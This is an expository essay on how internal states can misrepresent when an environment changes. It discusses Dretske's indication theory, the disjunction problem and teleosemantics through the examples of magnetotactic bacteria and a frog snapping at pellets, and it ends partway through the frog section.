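# Misrepresentation and indeterminacy in tracking systems when the environment changes

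## Tracking, representing and getting it wrong

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a coastline or a belief for a state of affairs. What it represents is its *content*, which determines when the representation is correct. Philosophers of mind have long asked what gives a state inside an animal its content, and people who study trained neural networks now ask the same about patterns of activity in those networks. The question gets hard when the environment changes, because many internal states track one thing by responding to another that usually accompanies it, and in new surroundings the two may no longer occur together.

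A car's fuel gauge tracks the amount of petrol in the tank using a float that rests on the liquid's surface. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle still swings to full. We could say that the gauge misrepresents the amount of fuel, or that it correctly shows the level of the liquid. The amount of petrol is the *target*, the property that the needle's position has the function of tracking. The liquid level is the *cue*, the property that the mechanism responds to. A system's *native environment* is the surroundings in which selection, learning, training or a designer gave its states their role. In the gauge's native environment, tanks hold petrol, so the liquid level varies with the amount of petrol and we don't need to choose between the two descriptions.

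People build fuel gauges to show how much fuel is in a tank, so a gauge that reads full when the tank holds water is wrong. But nobody built the frog's eye, and the engineers who train a network do not assign a purpose to each pattern that forms inside it. If states of the eye or the network can be wrong, something other than a maker's intention must make them wrong.

### Smoke cannot be mistaken

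Something *tracks* a condition if it varies reliably with that condition, whether or not the condition causes it to vary. Smoke tracks fire, which produces it. A falling barometer tracks coming storms because low air pressure causes both the fall and the storms.

Tracking of this sort does not allow for falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots, given ordinary background conditions, entail that she has measles. If she does not have it, then the spots did not mean measles, and the only mistake was made by whoever concluded that she did. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", however, keeps its meaning when she is well, and is then false. Beliefs can likewise *misrepresent*, meaning that they can occur when the condition they represent does not hold.

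The philosopher Dretske, whose work is the starting point for much of this debate, argued that a system that gets things right has something "approximating meaning" only if it also has "the capacity to get things wrong" (quoted in Egan, *How to Think about Mental Content*). Misrepresentation also helps explain behavior. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. That person reaches left for things that are on the right, and the natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet both people's visual states depend equally tightly on the scene, so they carry the same amount of information about it. Someone who looks only at how much information a state carries will find no error in either person. This information-only notion of representation is enough for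 many purposes and, as Baker and colleagues note, is fairly common in machine learning.

Tracking alone is not enough to explain a network's mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the possibility of misrepresentation a condition on representation, and describes a hypothetical network that matches a simple circuit almost perfectly but fails to distinguish two different inputs. According to the paper, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the two inputs as the same, and this may help explain why it outputs the wrong label.

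### Indication and the doorbell

Dretske's term for the strictest kind of tracking is *indication*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) states the definition, an event of type R indicates that a condition C holds if and only if

1. C does in fact hold, and
2. the probability of C, given R, is one, so long as certain background or "channel" conditions hold.

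In symbols, the second clause is P(C | R) = 1, with the background fixed. The condition runs in one direction only, so smoke can indicate fire even if some fires produce no smoke, but not if smoke occurs without fire. Dretske's earlier version, from 1981, made the probability relative to what the signal's receiver already knows. He had to change that because knowledge has content, and a theory meant to explain content cannot assume it.

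The first clause makes "misindication" impossible. If C does not hold, R does not indicate C falsely; it does not indicate C at all.

Dretske's favourite example is a doorbell. When it rings, somebody is at the door, provided that the wires are intact and no demon is pressing the button. Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* includes both conditions among the channel conditions it reports. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske considers what would happen if squirrels took to ringing doorbells. The probability of a person at the door, given a ring, would drop below one, and the ring would stop indicating a person, even though the button and wiring had not changed. Because indication depends on the probability for rings of that type, even a ring caused by a real visitor would no longer indicate a visitor. The ring would still indicate a more immediate cause. Feser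 (2010) reports Dretske's view that when a fault makes a bell ring, the ring naturally means only that current is flowing in the circuit.

So a change in the neighbourhood can destroy an indication while leaving the indicator as it was. It is unclear how often the strict relation holds even without such changes. Scarantino points to children who ring doorbells and run away. This is normal on many streets, so the probability of a visitor given a ring was never quite one. One could add "no children" and "no squirrels" to the channel conditions, but with enough such additions almost any signal would indicate almost anything.

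Many philosophers have therefore adopted weaker definitions. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* takes one from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which a state carries information about a condition if, within some region and for some common natural reason, the condition is more likely when the state occurs than when it does not. This is close to tracking in the everyday sense, and it depends on the surroundings just as indication does. In Stegmann's example, footprints raise the probability of quail in a forest by 94 per cent, but if pheasants with the same feet also live there, the figure falls to 54 per cent.

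Lowering the required probability, however, does not make error possible. If a footprint carries only the information that quail are *probably* nearby, a print left by a pheasant is no more false than the others.

### Why the crude causal theory rules out error

The simplest way to explain content in terms of tracking is what Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, called the crude causal theory. In the encyclopedia's wording, slightly simplified, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the cause of R is always the presence of an F. The theory is a reasonable first guess, since thoughts of cats might be about cats because cats cause them, but it has trouble describing mistakes.

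1. Joan has an internal state R, which cats usually cause. Suppose that R represents that a cat is present.
2. A small fox now causes R. The natural description is that Joan is wrong: R represents a cat, and there is no cat.
3. On the theory, though, R represents cats only if cats alone cause R, and a fox has just caused it. R therefore did not have the content *a cat is present*.
4. The content that fits everything that causes R is *a cat or a small fox is present*.
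5. A small fox is present. So R is true, and Joan has made no mistake.

The same problem arises beyond the fox example. Whatever causes an apparent error becomes part of the representation's content, so the representation turns out to be true. In *Covariance II*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Cummins, he writes that "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content." This is called the *disjunction problem* because the content becomes an "or" statement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) lists it first among the things that any theory of representation has to deal with, including in machine learning.

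Cummins gives two reasons why the crude theory cannot account for error by saying that cats cause R reliably and foxes only now and then. First, if the fox's appearance is described in enough detail (this fox, in that light, at such a distance), it will reliably cause R again. Second, some errors are regular. A person who always takes shrews for mice is wrong every time, which the crude theory implies is impossible. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes the same point against more refined theories, including Dretske's. It could turn out that nothing in the world is coloured, and then our experiences of colour would be mistaken in the same way each time. Regular errors matter when the environment changes, because the wrong cause may then be the usual one.

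A more promising reply is that only causes operating in normal conditions, such as good light and a sensible distance, determine what R represents. Foxes are not mistaken for cats in those conditions. But the light that reaches the eye from a cat causes R in normal conditions too, so the restriction gives no reason to exclude that light from R's content. The reply also fails in cases like the fuel gauge, because if normal conditions are those of the native environment, cue and target are both present in them, and a rule based only on those conditions will include both in the content.

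Fodor's own solution was that the "mouse" state means *mouse* because the link from shrews to the state depends on the link from mice, and not the other way round. Shrews cause the state only because mice do, since both look mousey, but mice would still cause it even if one learned to tell shrews apart. Cummins replies that both links run through the mousey look. If that look stopped causing the state, neither animal would cause it, so the dependence is mutual. If mice lost the look, say through a disfiguring disease, shrews would still cause the state. The asymmetry appears only if one imagines breaking the links in a different way for each half of the comparison. In the terms used above, the mousey look is the cue, and Fodor's test does not obviously show that the state represents the mouse rather than the cue.

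### What a heart is for

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. A list of a part's effects does not show which of them is its function, so something else must determine that.

On the most common view, the *function* of a part is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. Ancestral hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and breed, which is part of why hearts exist today. The noise they made did not help, so it is not their function. Karen Neander's more exact definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, is that a part's proper function is to do what earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused selection of the genotype behind the part. On some versions of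 the account, only recent selection counts, because a penguin's flippers, for example, no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did. Several authors also allow learning to confer functions, and Dretske's account relies on conditioning.

Because function depends on what earlier hearts did, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, but fails to perform it. Larry Wright's pioneering analysis from the 1970s had trouble with such cases because it required a part to actually produce the effect that is its function. Later authors dropped this requirement. The main rival account identifies a part's function with what it contributes to some larger activity of the system. Critics object that if a part's function is just what it can do now, a part that loses the ability also loses the function, and so cannot malfunction.

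A mechanism can fail without being damaged. Healthy lungs, for example, do not supply oxygen under water. In most of the disputed cases, the mechanism is likewise intact, but its surroundings no longer suit it.

### Error as a function unfulfilled

*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories on which the content of a state depends on its function. In Dretske's version, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If learning gave Joan's R the function of indicating cats, then R fails to perform that function when the fox sets it off and no cat is there. R's content stays the same, because it depends on how R acquired its function, so R is false. The argument from the crude theory therefore fails at its third step, which assumed that a single stray cause could change what the state had represented all along. Most defenders of teleosemantics accept the drawback that two creatures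 alike in every physical detail could differ in what their states represent if their histories differed.

It is harder to say which function a state has. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes a cat, Zoey, who as a kitten found food in the dish whenever she went to look after a certain sound. Through conditioning, the internal state that registered the sound came to make her come running. If the sound of poured marbles now sets off the same state, then on Richardson's reading Zoey misrepresents, because the state's function is to indicate the sound of *food* being poured. But perhaps the state represents food, since food made the habit worth having. Or conditioning may have attached the running to a certain rattle, whatever makes it, in which case Zoey is right, because the marbles do rattle. Her history is the same on all three readings.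 Dretske met this difficulty in bacteria that a magnet can lead astray, and rival forms of teleosemantics differ over how to resolve it.

Four questions keep the issues apart in a case like Zoey's.

1. **What is the target?** For Zoey it is presumably food, since food is what the habit brought her.
2. **What is the cue?** An experiment can often find this out, by varying one property while holding the others still. If marbles work as well as dry food, the cue is something in the sound that both share.
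3. **What separated them?** Somebody poured marbles. Zoey's ears and brain are as they were, so this is a failure of the underwater kind, without damage.
4. **What would make one reading of the state correct?** Candidates include the history that put the state in place, the use that the rest of the system makes of it and, for an artefact, the purposes of its designers. These can disagree, and it is also possible that none of them decides the matter, in which case there is no fact about whether Zoey was wrong.

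## Bacteria steered by a magnet

A cat has several senses and learns all its life, which complicates Zoey's case. In his chapter "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske considered a much simpler organism, a marine bacterium that carries its own magnet. He wanted an example of error that didn't depend on human purposes. When faulty wiring makes a doorbell ring, Feser explains, we call the ring wrong only because people gave doorbells the function of indicating that someone is pressing the button. Dretske suggested that some functions come from nature instead. If a part with such a function failed to perform it, the failure might be what he called "nature's way of making a mistake".

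### Swimming north to go down

Many aquatic bacteria build *magnetosomes*, tiny crystals of magnetic iron minerals that usually lie in a chain inside the cell. The Earth's magnetic field turns the chain like a compass needle, and the cell turns with it. The cell then uses its flagella to swim along the field line. In the Northern Hemisphere the field lines slope downward toward the north, more steeply further from the equator, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down. The sediment at the bottom has little or no oxygen. Dretske's bacteria need such conditions, and the oxygen-rich water near the surface kills them.

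If bacteria benefit from swimming down, then those in the Southern Hemisphere, where the field slopes the other way, should swim south. Frankel and colleagues (1980) found magnetic bacteria in southern sediments that do. The researchers also found that they could permanently reverse a cell's magnetic polarity. In northern bacteria, a magnetic pulse of one or two microseconds can do this, making the cell swim the opposite way.

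There are two ways to make a northern bacterium swim in the wrong direction. One is to hold a bar magnet near it, oriented against the Earth's field, so that it follows the magnet's field up into oxygen-rich water. The other is to move it to the Southern Hemisphere, where it still swims toward geomagnetic north, which is upward there.

*Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment* describes an experiment similar to the second case. The experimenters kept bacteria in containers of sediment under an artificial field that pointed upward, as the Earth's field does in the south. After 14 days they could hardly detect any north-seeking cells. Cells whose polarity they had reversed beforehand stayed near their starting depth, which suited them. The paper calls the north-seekers' response to the field "incorrect", but this only means that they swam in a direction that did not suit that field. It does not settle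 whether anything inside the cells was false.

### What the magnetosomes are for

Dretske found it plausible to say that the lured bacterium has made a mistake, but argued that nothing forces us to say so. On this description, the bacterium has magnetosomes because they led its ancestors to oxygen-free water, so their function is to indicate where such water is, and beside the bar magnet they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Richardson report his argument against having to accept this description roughly as follows.

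1. The bacterium has only one way of detecting oxygen-free water, which is through the local magnetic field.
2. In northern waters, the alignment of the magnetosomes indicates the direction of the local field. Because the field slopes down, it also indicates the direction of oxygen-free water.
3. The alignment helped the bacterium's ancestors by indicating oxygen-free water, and it did that by indicating the direction of the field. If there was selection for the first, there was also selection for the second.
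4. We can therefore say that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, or that they have the function of indicating the direction of the local field. Their history fits both descriptions.
5. On the first description, the bacterium beside the magnet misrepresents its surroundings. On the second it does not, because the magnetosomes point along the local field as they always have.
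6. Nothing in the theory so far favours the first description, so this is not a clear case of misrepresentation.

A third description is that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating geomagnetic north. On this description, they misrepresent when a magnet turns the local field away from the Earth's field, but not after the move to the south, where they still indicate north even though north no longer leads down.

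| What the alignment represents | In northern waters | Beside the bar magnet | In the Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of oxygen-free water | correct | wrong | wrong |
| The direction of geomagnetic north | correct | wrong | correct |
| The direction of the local field | correct | correct | correct |

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is harmless on its own. A heart pumps blood by contracting, and we can say that it has the function of doing both. The problem arises when functions are supposed to fix content. A function of indicating one thing and a function of indicating another give two different conditions for being correct, and a magnet can make one hold without the other. The argument requires only that the bacterium reaches one condition by means of the other, whereas Fodor's argument about frogs and flies requires its two conditions always to occur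 together. Later defenders of teleosemantics tried to choose between the two conditions at step 4, Ruth Millikan by asking what the systems that use a state need and Neander by asking what the state responds to.

Dretske could not solve the problem by accepting that bacteria don't represent anything, because the same argument applies to human vision. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object some distance away. But their visual state indicates the chair only by indicating the light it reflects and the pattern of firing in the retina. By the reasoning of step 3, the state could just as well represent the light. Yet people walk over to chairs and sit on them, which would make little sense if they represented only the light. Philosophers call this the problem of *distal content*. A theory based on indication has to explain why a state represents the distal thing and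 not the proximal conditions through which information about it arrives.

### Adding a second sensor

The bacterium relies on a single cue, the magnetic field. Richardson imagines adding a light sensor, since bright light is a sign of dangerous surface water. Either the field or the light can then trigger the state that sends the bacterium downward. Since neither is necessary, it seems wrong to say that the state has the function of indicating the magnetic field, or of indicating the light. The direction in which the oxygen runs out is common to both cases, so indicating that direction appears to be the state's function.

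But the occasions also have a disjunction of cues in common. Call the state R, the target F, the field s₁, and the light s₂. Each time R occurs, at least one of s₁ and s₂ is present. So if P(F | R) = 1 in the native environment, then P(s₁ or s₂ | R) = 1 there too, and R indicated F by indicating "s₁ or s₂". An opponent can repeat step 3 word for word with the disjunction in place of the magnetic field. s₁ is present beside the bar magnet, so "s₁ or s₂" is true and the bacterium has again made no mistake.

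The second sensor rules out the field alone as R's content, but it doesn't rule out the longer description, and adding more sensors would only lengthen the list. This is the disjunction problem again, except that the items on the list are the normal means by which the system works, not stray causes like Joan's fox. An appeal to normal conditions therefore won't remove these items.

### Learning new routes to the same thing

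Dretske answered that the list of cues must stay open-ended. Suppose an animal avoids a poisonous plant by its smell. It encounters a certain leaf shape along with the smell, and through conditioning it begins to avoid the shape too. Later it learns to avoid a colour in the same way. At any moment a finite list of cues triggers its avoidance, but the list changes from month to month. If the content of the animal's state were the list, the content would change each time the animal learned a new cue, but Dretske assumed that the content stays the same. In Richardson's illustration, the word "cow" still refers to cows however many ways of recognising them a person learns. The plant stays the same as the list of cues changes, so the state represents the plant.

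On this view, an organism can misrepresent only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distal thing. The bacterium can't do this, so its internal states have no determinate content and it makes no mistake. The animal can learn in this way, so it misrepresents a harmless plant when the plant has the right leaf shape and triggers its avoidance.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that content does not change. This is easy to grant for a word in a public language, but an opponent could say that a conditioned animal's state represented the smell in spring and the smell or the leaf shape by autumn. If that sounds odd, it may be because we already think of the state as being about the plant, which is what the argument was meant to establish. The way conditioning works poses another difficulty. The leaf shape became a cue because it went with the smell, so the smell stays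 constant through the lessons just as the plant does. An opponent could therefore say that the state has the function of indicating the smell, sometimes directly and sometimes through other cues. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, Slater (1990) similarly argues that Dretske's appeal to learning and to time-invariant meaning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

Barry Loewer raised a simpler objection in 1987. An animal's conditioning ends when it dies, so it learns only a limited number of routes. The complete list of those routes is a closed disjunction, and one can say that the state was recruited to indicate it. Loewer considered whether Dretske could appeal to the routes that an animal *could* have learned, and was unsure that this would work. One reason for doubt is that an animal could have learned bad routes as well as good ones, since suitable training could make it avoid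 almost anything. To keep only the routes that lead to the poisonous plant, we would have to know already that the state is about the plant. Appealing to possible lessons also departs from Dretske's original idea that a state's actual history gives it a function.

Another objection is that if misrepresentation requires learning, states produced by innate sensory systems can't be mistaken. Much of perception seems to be innate, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists hold that certain core concepts are innate too. An animal born with depth perception can presumably suffer illusions of depth before it learns a new way of judging distance.

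### What changed in 1988

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske required conditioning only for content that explains what an animal does, and no longer for content in general. On this account, an internal indicator becomes a belief, or something like one, when learning connects it to a movement *because* of what it indicates. For example, a rat's perceptual state comes to cause bar-pressing because it indicates that a light is on, and pressing the bar while the light is on brings food.

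The change answers the objection about innate perception. But Dretske relied on the open-ended list to exclude proximal cues, and only learners have such lists. If innate states have content without learning, we need another reason to say that they represent chairs and not light. The argument about the bacterium therefore returns to step 4.

Even when learning does occur, it is not clear that it picks out a single function. In the rat experiment as Stich (1990) describes it in *Building Belief*, when the experimenter closes one switch, the light comes on and a second switch closes, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. After training, the rat's state indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that pressing the bar will now bring Rat Chow and, more generally, that it will bring food. Stich had no idea how to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating,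 and Dretske had offered no analysis of functions that would decide it. Some of the candidates concern the light and others concern what will happen if the rat presses the bar, so they are not all links in a chain that ends at the rat's eye. An account of acquiring new sensory routes doesn't show how to choose between them.

### How strict indication would have to be

Fodor's doubt was about an earlier stage of the theory. Selection can favour a type of state for doing something only if states of that type do it. So if R acquired its function because it indicated F, Rs must have indicated F during that process. Strict indication requires the probability of F to be one given any event of type R, so no R can have occurred without F in the learner's surroundings during that period. The animal must make no errors while it learns and can begin to make them only afterwards. Fodor questioned whether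 this happens, or happens often enough. An animal that later mistakes a harmless plant for a poisonous one probably made the same mistake while learning.

Dretske could reply that the probability has to equal one only under the right channel conditions, which might exclude bad light or a distracted animal. But "not distracted" describes the animal's mind, so this reply would assume content, as his 1981 definition did. Dretske sometimes wrote of the "maximally indicated" state, which suggests that indication comes in degrees, but he did not develop the idea, and his 1981 book argues against loosening the requirement.

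The bacteria give Fodor's doubt some support, with natural selection in place of learning. According to *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria*, cells in sediment can navigate even when their alignment with the field is as low as 1 per cent. The way a single cell points is then very weak evidence of the field's direction, let alone of where the oxygen runs out. In *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026) grew a freshwater species, *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense*, for ten or more generations in artificial fields that favoured one swimming direction. Most cells came to swim that way, but no culture ever contained only one type. Selection evidently required only a bias large enough to affect survival, not a perfect correlation, so a theory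 that describes what selection did would have to use one of the weaker, probabilistic notions of information.

Requiring a probability of one also raises the question of where a native environment ends. In Stich's example, birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and the harmless viceroy has evolved to look like the monarch. A bird's state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are common. If one species of bird lives across a region with many viceroys at one end and none at the other, Stich sees no principled way to say where the indication changes, and so no way to say whether a bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy is wrong.

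Magnetic bacteria live along a gradient of this kind. Weigel and Pfeiffer cite surveys in which north-seekers and south-seekers were about equally common near the magnetic equator, where the field is almost level. Where the field sloped upward by more than six degrees, south-seekers outnumbered north-seekers more than ten to one. As a northern bacterium drifts south, the slope flattens gradually and the advantage of swimming north shrinks with it, so the bacterium crosses no line at which its alignment stops indicating the way down.

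### A cell that also senses oxygen

In step 1 of his argument, Dretske assumes that the bacterium has only one way of detecting oxygen-free water. Microbiologists now think that magnetic alignment works together with *aerotaxis*, movement guided by oxygen concentration, and that the oxygen sense plays the larger part. Herz, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *A Two‐Protein Chemoreceptor Complex Regulates Oxygen Thresholds in Bacterial Magneto‐Aerotaxis*, counted 55 genes for chemical receptors in *M. gryphiswaldense*. They deleted several that seemed likely to help sense oxygen and identified a two-protein receptor that drives cells away from high oxygen concentrations, even without a magnetic field. In a narrow glass tube open to the air at one end, normal cells gathered in a sharp band about 3 millimetres below the surface, while cells without the receptor formed a more diffuse band at about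 1.8 millimetres, where there is more oxygen.

The magnetosomes give the cell a line to swim along, so it searches in one dimension instead of three. Oxygen determines which way it swims along that line. In earlier experiments that Weigel and Pfeiffer describe, cells in oxygen-free surroundings swam opposite to their usual direction and switched as soon as oxygen reached them. They settle where the water contains 2 to 4 micromoles of oxygen per litre, compared with 216 at the surface, so "oxygen-free water" isn't quite the right target for this species either. Marine bacteria also need both the magnetic line and a response to oxygen. *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria* explains that the oxygen gradient in the top few millimetres of marine sediment keeps shifting with currents, microbial activity and the tide, so a cell that only ever swam down would often miss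 the right layer.

So step 1 is false of the best-studied species, and probably of the bacteria that Dretske had in mind. His conclusion might survive this, since he had an answer to a second sensor. But the light sensor in the thought experiment was another way of triggering the same response, which is why an opponent could join the two cues with an "or". In the real cell the two senses do different jobs. (The real cell also responds to light, as it happens. Blue light sent Weigel and Pfeiffer's bacteria toward the surface, the opposite of what the imagined sensor would do.)

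The harm in Dretske's example is real even in a species with a good oxygen sense, which we might expect to rescue a cell that the field is leading the wrong way. Weigel and Pfeiffer grew bacteria in one field and then placed them in an oxygen gradient with the field reversed. The band that formed at the right oxygen level was 70 to 75 per cent weaker at its peak than with bacteria that matched the field. The mismatched cells also did clearly worse than mutants with no magnetosomes at all.

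In a mismatched cell, the magnetosomes are lined up with the local field and the receptors correctly register too much oxygen. The cell goes wrong in how it combines the two, because a direction of swimming that used to lead to less oxygen now leads to more. If something in the cell is false, it would have to be a state with a content like "less oxygen this way", which depends on both senses. The magnetosomes alone are a poor candidate, and it isn't clear that anything in the cell detects their alignment. Some researchers have proposed that a related species actively senses the field, but Herz and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the receptors they deleted. If the field simply turns the cell, as wind turns a weathervane, the crystals may have the function of steering without the function of *indicating* anything, and Dretske's theory would then assign them no content.

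The microbiology also weakens the third description in the table, on which the alignment represents geomagnetic north. Weigel and Pfeiffer's cultures took only about ten generations to adopt the swimming direction that suited an artificial field, and the Earth's field has reversed over geological time. Lineages that lived through a reversal swam north in one period and south in another. They benefited from reaching low oxygen in both, which counts against the view that the mechanism is for finding geomagnetic north. It doesn't count against the view that the alignment represents the local field, because the magnetosomes lined up with that field in both periods. On accounts that count only recent selection, the descendants of a transplanted bacterium would soon adapt to the south, and any error would last only until they did.

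### South-seekers in a northern pond

Steps 2 and 3 rely on the claim that northern bacteria swim north and that this takes them where they need to go. Earlier researchers had reported that more than 99 per cent of northern bacteria with a preferred direction swam north. *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere* (Simmons et al., 2006) reports dense populations of south-seeking bacteria in Salt Pond, a small marine basin in Massachusetts. Over 90 per cent of one type, which the researchers named the "barbell" for its shape, and nearly all of a second type, a small rod, swam south when exposed to the oxygen in ordinary air. North-seeking bacteria lived in the same water. The following summer, south-seekers made up on average 12 per cent of magnetic bacteria in the less oxygen-depleted layers and 1.3 per cent in the more depleted ones, though the figures varied greatly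 between samples.

It is hard to see how barbells could flourish if swimming south took them up into the oxygen. Simmons and colleagues suspected that the laboratory test was misleading. It exposes cells to far more oxygen than they meet in the pond and lacks the pond's gradients of iron and sulphur, so a cell that swims south in a drop of water under a microscope may behave differently in the pond. This is difficult to check. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), a news item from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, quotes Simmons as saying that biologists had cultivated only a few species and could not observe the bacteria's behaviour directly in the environment.

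This is awkward for the philosophical example, because the picture of a northern bacterium following its magnet down to safety comes partly from such tests. We don't know what magnetic alignment did for the ancestors of barbells, so the first description in step 4 is unsupported for them, and we have no basis for asking whether a barbell beside a magnet is wrong. The usual account still looks sound for most northern bacteria, since the sediment experiments and Weigel and Pfeiffer's competition between north-seekers and south-seekers both show cells doing better when their polarity suits the field. But it is a hypothesis about each population, and the direction a cell swims in the laboratory does not establish it.

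### Whether bacteria represent anything

Tyler Burge (2010) rejected the question of which of two things the bacterium's states represent in Dretske's example. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) explains his objection that a bacterium only *registers information*. Its states depend on conditions around it and have biological functions, but they are not representations. One can assign conditions of accuracy to such states, but according to Burge, "invoking them gains no empirical traction".

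The lured bacterium supports Burge's view. The magnet turns the cell, the flagella drive it forward and the oxygen kills it. Saying that the cell falsely represented the way to the mud doesn't help us predict or explain anything further. By contrast, the error of the person in prism glasses explained why they reached to the left.

Dretske later replied to part of this with the example of a speedometer. A simple speedometer measures how fast the axle turns, and the same rotation means a different road speed on larger tyres, so someone has to calibrate it for the car. It still represents the car's speed, by means of the axle's rotation. By analogy, a bacterium could represent low oxygen by means of magnetism. De Sá Pereira finds this unconvincing where a simpler account is available. The analogy also relies on the fact that people designed the speedometer to show speed. Nobody designed the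 bacterium, and the doorbell example had already led Dretske to look for a case without designers.

Burge holds that representation begins with *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to track one property of the environment through very different patterns of stimulation. A tiger stalking a deer keeps track of the deer's size as the distance changes and its colour as the light changes. De Sá Pereira accepts that bacteria lack this capacity but thinks that Dretske's approach can still work for animals like the tiger, because tracking prey accurately is part of what the tiger's perceptual states are for. Burge denies that accuracy and function match this closely. An animal that runs from a predator that isn't there has misperceived, but its readiness to run may be doing what it was selected to do. The tiger example only partly answers this objection, because even if accurate perception helps a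 hunter, it doesn't follow that every inaccurate perception is a failure of some biological function.

Neither Burge nor Dretske in 1986 credits bacteria with determinate content. They disagree about an animal that is born with perceptual constancy and never learns a new way to detect anything. Burge would say that it perceives and can be mistaken, while Dretske's 1986 view denies both. Constancy has some of the appeal of Dretske's open-ended learning, because in both cases many proximal conditions lead to a single distal one. But an innate system responds to a fixed range of stimulation, however wide, so an opponent can still describe its function as indicating that some pattern in that range is present. Dretske needed to rule out this description by appeal to functions, because he was trying to reduce representation to biology. Burge doesn't need to, because he takes representation to be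 a basic notion in psychology that can't be reduced in this way.

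## The frog that snaps at pellets

A frog can see a fly from a distance and hit it with its tongue, so it is a better candidate than a bacterium for having representations. But its hunting is almost entirely innate. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) notes that frogs can get used to a stimulus but can't learn new ways of telling prey from other things, so Dretske's 1986 appeal to learning doesn't help here. If someone shoots a small dark pellet past a frog, the frog snaps at it as it would at a fly. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog has made a mistake.

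### What a frog's eye responds to

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes recordings from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. The researchers looked for the stimulus that made a fibre most active, then varied its features to find out which mattered. Each fibre collects signals from many receptor cells across a patch of the retina, and it responds mostly to the pattern of light and dark within that patch, not to the brightness.

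Lettvin and colleagues found four types of fibre. One type, the convexity detectors, responds best when a dark object smaller than the fibre's receptive field (the area it covers) enters the field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. The response doesn't change with the lighting or when a picture of grass and flowers moves behind the object, and the picture alone produces no response. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The recordings don't fully justify that name, because anything with the same size, darkness and movement would have produced the same response. The cue can also be missing when the target is present. Lettvin and colleagues pointed out that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

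Toads also take shape into account. According to the encyclopedia article *Vision in toads*, a toad will either turn to catch a moving object or duck and flee, depending on the object's size and shape. A crawling worm's image is long in the direction it moves, whereas the image of a snake with a raised head is long across that direction. Jörg-Peter Ewert, whose experiments the article describes, found that toads use the optic tectum and a neighbouring part of the thalamus to tell prey from other things. Frogs need the thalamus too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or its own limbs. So the state that philosophers argue about is best understood as whatever brain signal triggers the snap, rather than the firing of one fibre from the eye.

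The visual signal that guides a frog's fly-catching does only that job. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau cites physiological research according to which frogs use one channel of visual information to catch flies, another to get around obstacles and a third to jump away from looming threats. Brain injuries can affect one of these abilities without the others.

A pellet of the right size has every property that the fly-catching channel responds to, and nothing in a healthy frog's visual system responds to whether an object is edible. When a brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand, we can call that a mistake without deciding whether the signal represents flies or small specks, because a hand is neither. It is harder to say whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake, because the frog is healthy and only its surroundings are unusual.

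### Flies and small dark things

Fodor once devised a theory of content based on functions, but he soon rejected it and became one of the approach's most persistent critics. His argument about the frog assumes, for simplicity, that in its natural habitat all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Every snap at a fly was then also a snap at a small, dark, moving thing, with the same benefit to the frog. The mechanism's history therefore fits both the claim that its function is to detect flies and the claim that its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

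If content depends on function, the frog is wrong about the pellet if we describe its detector's function as detecting flies, but right if we describe it as detecting small, dark, moving things. Teleosemantics was meant to explain content without relying on such choices of description.

Fodor argues that natural selection is *extensional*, meaning that it depends on which objects an animal responds to and what happens as a result, however we describe those objects. Beliefs do depend on the description. A person can believe there is a fly on the wall without believing there is frog food on the wall, even if every fly is frog food.

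### Selection of and selection for

The standard reply uses a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984. Suppose a sieve lets only small grains of sand through, and all the small grains are dark. The result is a selection *of* dark grains, but the sieve selects *for* small size, because the grains fell through due to their size. "Selection for" is a causal notion, so it can distinguish two properties that always occur together, such as the heart's pumping and thumping, if only one of them caused the selection.

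Most philosophers accept this as an answer to Fodor's argument in its general form. If all the flies around a pond hummed at a pitch frogs couldn't hear, and the humming didn't affect the flies' value as food, frogs still wouldn't have been selected for catching things that hum.

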